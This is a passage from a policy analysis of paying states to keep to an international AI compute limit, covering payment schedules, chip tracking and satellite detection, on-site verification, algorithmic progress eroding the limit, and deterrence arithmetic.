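Equal annual payments make this worse. A state that receives $50 million at the end of each of five years would lose $250 million by leaving at the start, but only $50 million at the beginning of the fifth year. The payer could instead hold back $10 million from each payment and pay the withheld $50 million at the end of the five years.

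| Money lost by leaving at the start of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | $250 million | $200 million | $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| A fifth held back | $250 million | $210 million | $170 million | $130 million | $90 million |

The final payment could also depend on an inspection showing that the state had not stockpiled chips. But the payment would not influence what the state did after receiving it, so the payer would need to offer a new contract before the old one expired.

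Payments could also make the agreement last too long. Finke notes that some people may try to keep the restrictions after AI development has become safe. A government that earned more from the payments than it expected to earn from AI would have a reason to do this, and under Finke's rules it would also have a say in whether to accept the conditions for raising the limit. The payer could avoid this by fixing in advance how long the payments last, whatever happens to the limit.

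### Finding the chips

A payer can monitor forests by satellite, but AI chips are indoors, and the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions and train a prohibited model on the same day. The payer therefore has to find the chips and also learn what they are being used for.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that tracking new chips and supervising known ones are both feasible, and that hidden chips are the weak point. It reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work could probably trace all but about a million of the rest.

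A million missing chips, about 5 per cent of the total, would be enough for several secret programmes, whereas a map that missed 5 per cent of a country's forest clearing would still be accurate enough for most payments.

The next table combines Scher and colleagues' training times with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on satellites.

| H100s at one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Can satellites identify the site? |
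|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Usually, by its large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unreliably, because hospitals and hotels have similar equipment |
| 100 | 117 days | No, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the test involved no deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten say a state might manage to hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though hiding the larger one would be difficult.

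Monitors who overlook a 5-hectare forest clearing miss only 5 hectares of damage, whereas overlooking a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could mean missing the entire violation.

### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips is not enough, even if a state declares all of them. Under the flat payment in the earlier example, each state could keep almost 25,000 chips. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a training run on that many H100s could exceed the treaty's limit in about 11 hours.

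*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no technical obstacle to sending inspectors to data centres now, but notes that inspections require a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a study of AI auditing which found that the most demanding checks, designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

Several methods could help check compliance between visits. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could hinder it by fitting slower cables. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors evidence of what the chips had done without requiring both sides to trust the same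 processor, but someone would still have to check that evidence against the rules.

Monitoring devices inside the chips would be more convenient, but in 2025 Scher and colleagues expected it to take another two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable government. Until then, the state would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors could not identify. That makes verification much more burdensome for the state than forest monitoring, which does not stop anyone from using the forest.

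Verifying that a state is not building frontier AI is more intrusive than verifying that it is not clearing forest. Norway never needed to enter a Guyanese military base, but AI inspectors might have to enter such sites. Under the draft treaty, a surprise inspection requires the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to discover what the other was hiding. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, though they had a much clearer idea of what they were counting.

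### Why a fixed limit becomes looser

How quickly better algorithms and data loosen a fixed compute limit depends on the rate of progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* a year, then after *t* years

equivalent compute at the start = limit × *g*^*t*

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. The table shows how these rates would affect the draft treaty's two main thresholds if research continued as before.

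| Yearly factor | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ run after five years | H100s needed after three years to match 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| 3 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10²⁹ | 0.02 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a state could obey the limit throughout Finke's five-year term and still finish with a model that would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. To hold capability steady, members would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ operations by the end of the term, which is below the level at which the draft begins monitoring. Within three years, a single chip could do work that had taken 16 chips.

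The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the data. Epoch AI warns that such estimates rest on few data points and doubtful statistical assumptions.

A compute limit might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that work better at larger scales. If so, developers limited to small training runs would gain less from new methods than the table suggests. But the researchers extrapolated from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ operations. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement also came from better data, which the experiments did not cover.

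The draft's research restrictions are meant to stop the limit from loosening, but research is harder to observe than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice if they change jobs. Barnett warns that such checks would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

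A payment contract would need a limit that falls over time. The state would then give up more each year for the same fee, so it could reasonably ask for the fee to rise.

### Payment afterwards or in advance

If a payer waited to verify that a state had not built frontier AI, as forest payers wait for measured results, it could withhold the money when inspectors found a violation. But it would save only that year's fee, which would be trivial compared with the harm from a dangerous system. A state that had complied would also have to trust the payer to pay later, while falling behind its rivals.

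What deters a state from cheating is the amount it expects to lose. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of detecting a secret programme, the annual payment is *P* and the additional penalty is *F*. If the state cares only about money, it will comply when

gain from cheating < *q* × (*P* + *F*)

The table gives the largest gain that a $50 million payment could outweigh, with and without a $200 million penalty.

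| Chance of detection | No penalty | $200 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $45 million | $225 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $125 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $25 million |

Paying in advance has the same effect if the payer can recover the money, but otherwise has no effect. A government that has decided to race for superintelligence is unlikely to return it, so the state would have to leave a deposit with a third party before the agreement began. Few poor countries could afford a $200 million deposit, so the payer might have to build it up from the first years' fees.

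Refusing to supply new chips is a more practical penalty, because it does not depend on the offender's cooperation. But it takes effect slowly, since the state can keep using its existing chips until they wear out. Sanctions may also fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A combination of the two methods would suit AI better than the forest model. The payer would deposit the whole year's fee with a third party at the start, so the state would know the money existed. The third party would release a quarter of it after each satisfactory inspection. The draft treaty already requires states to update their chip registers every 90 days. A state would wait about three months for its first payment, compared with more than five years for Indonesia.

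Payment on delivery would work best for the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners and move them to monitored facilities. At 2025 prices, State A's 20,000 chips from the earlier example would cost about $620 million new, more than 12 times the flat annual fee of $50 million. But inspectors could count the chips as they left the country, and State A could not restart its programme by switching them back on. The payer would have to make sure State A could not use the money to buy replacements, which again depends on tracking every new chip from the factory.
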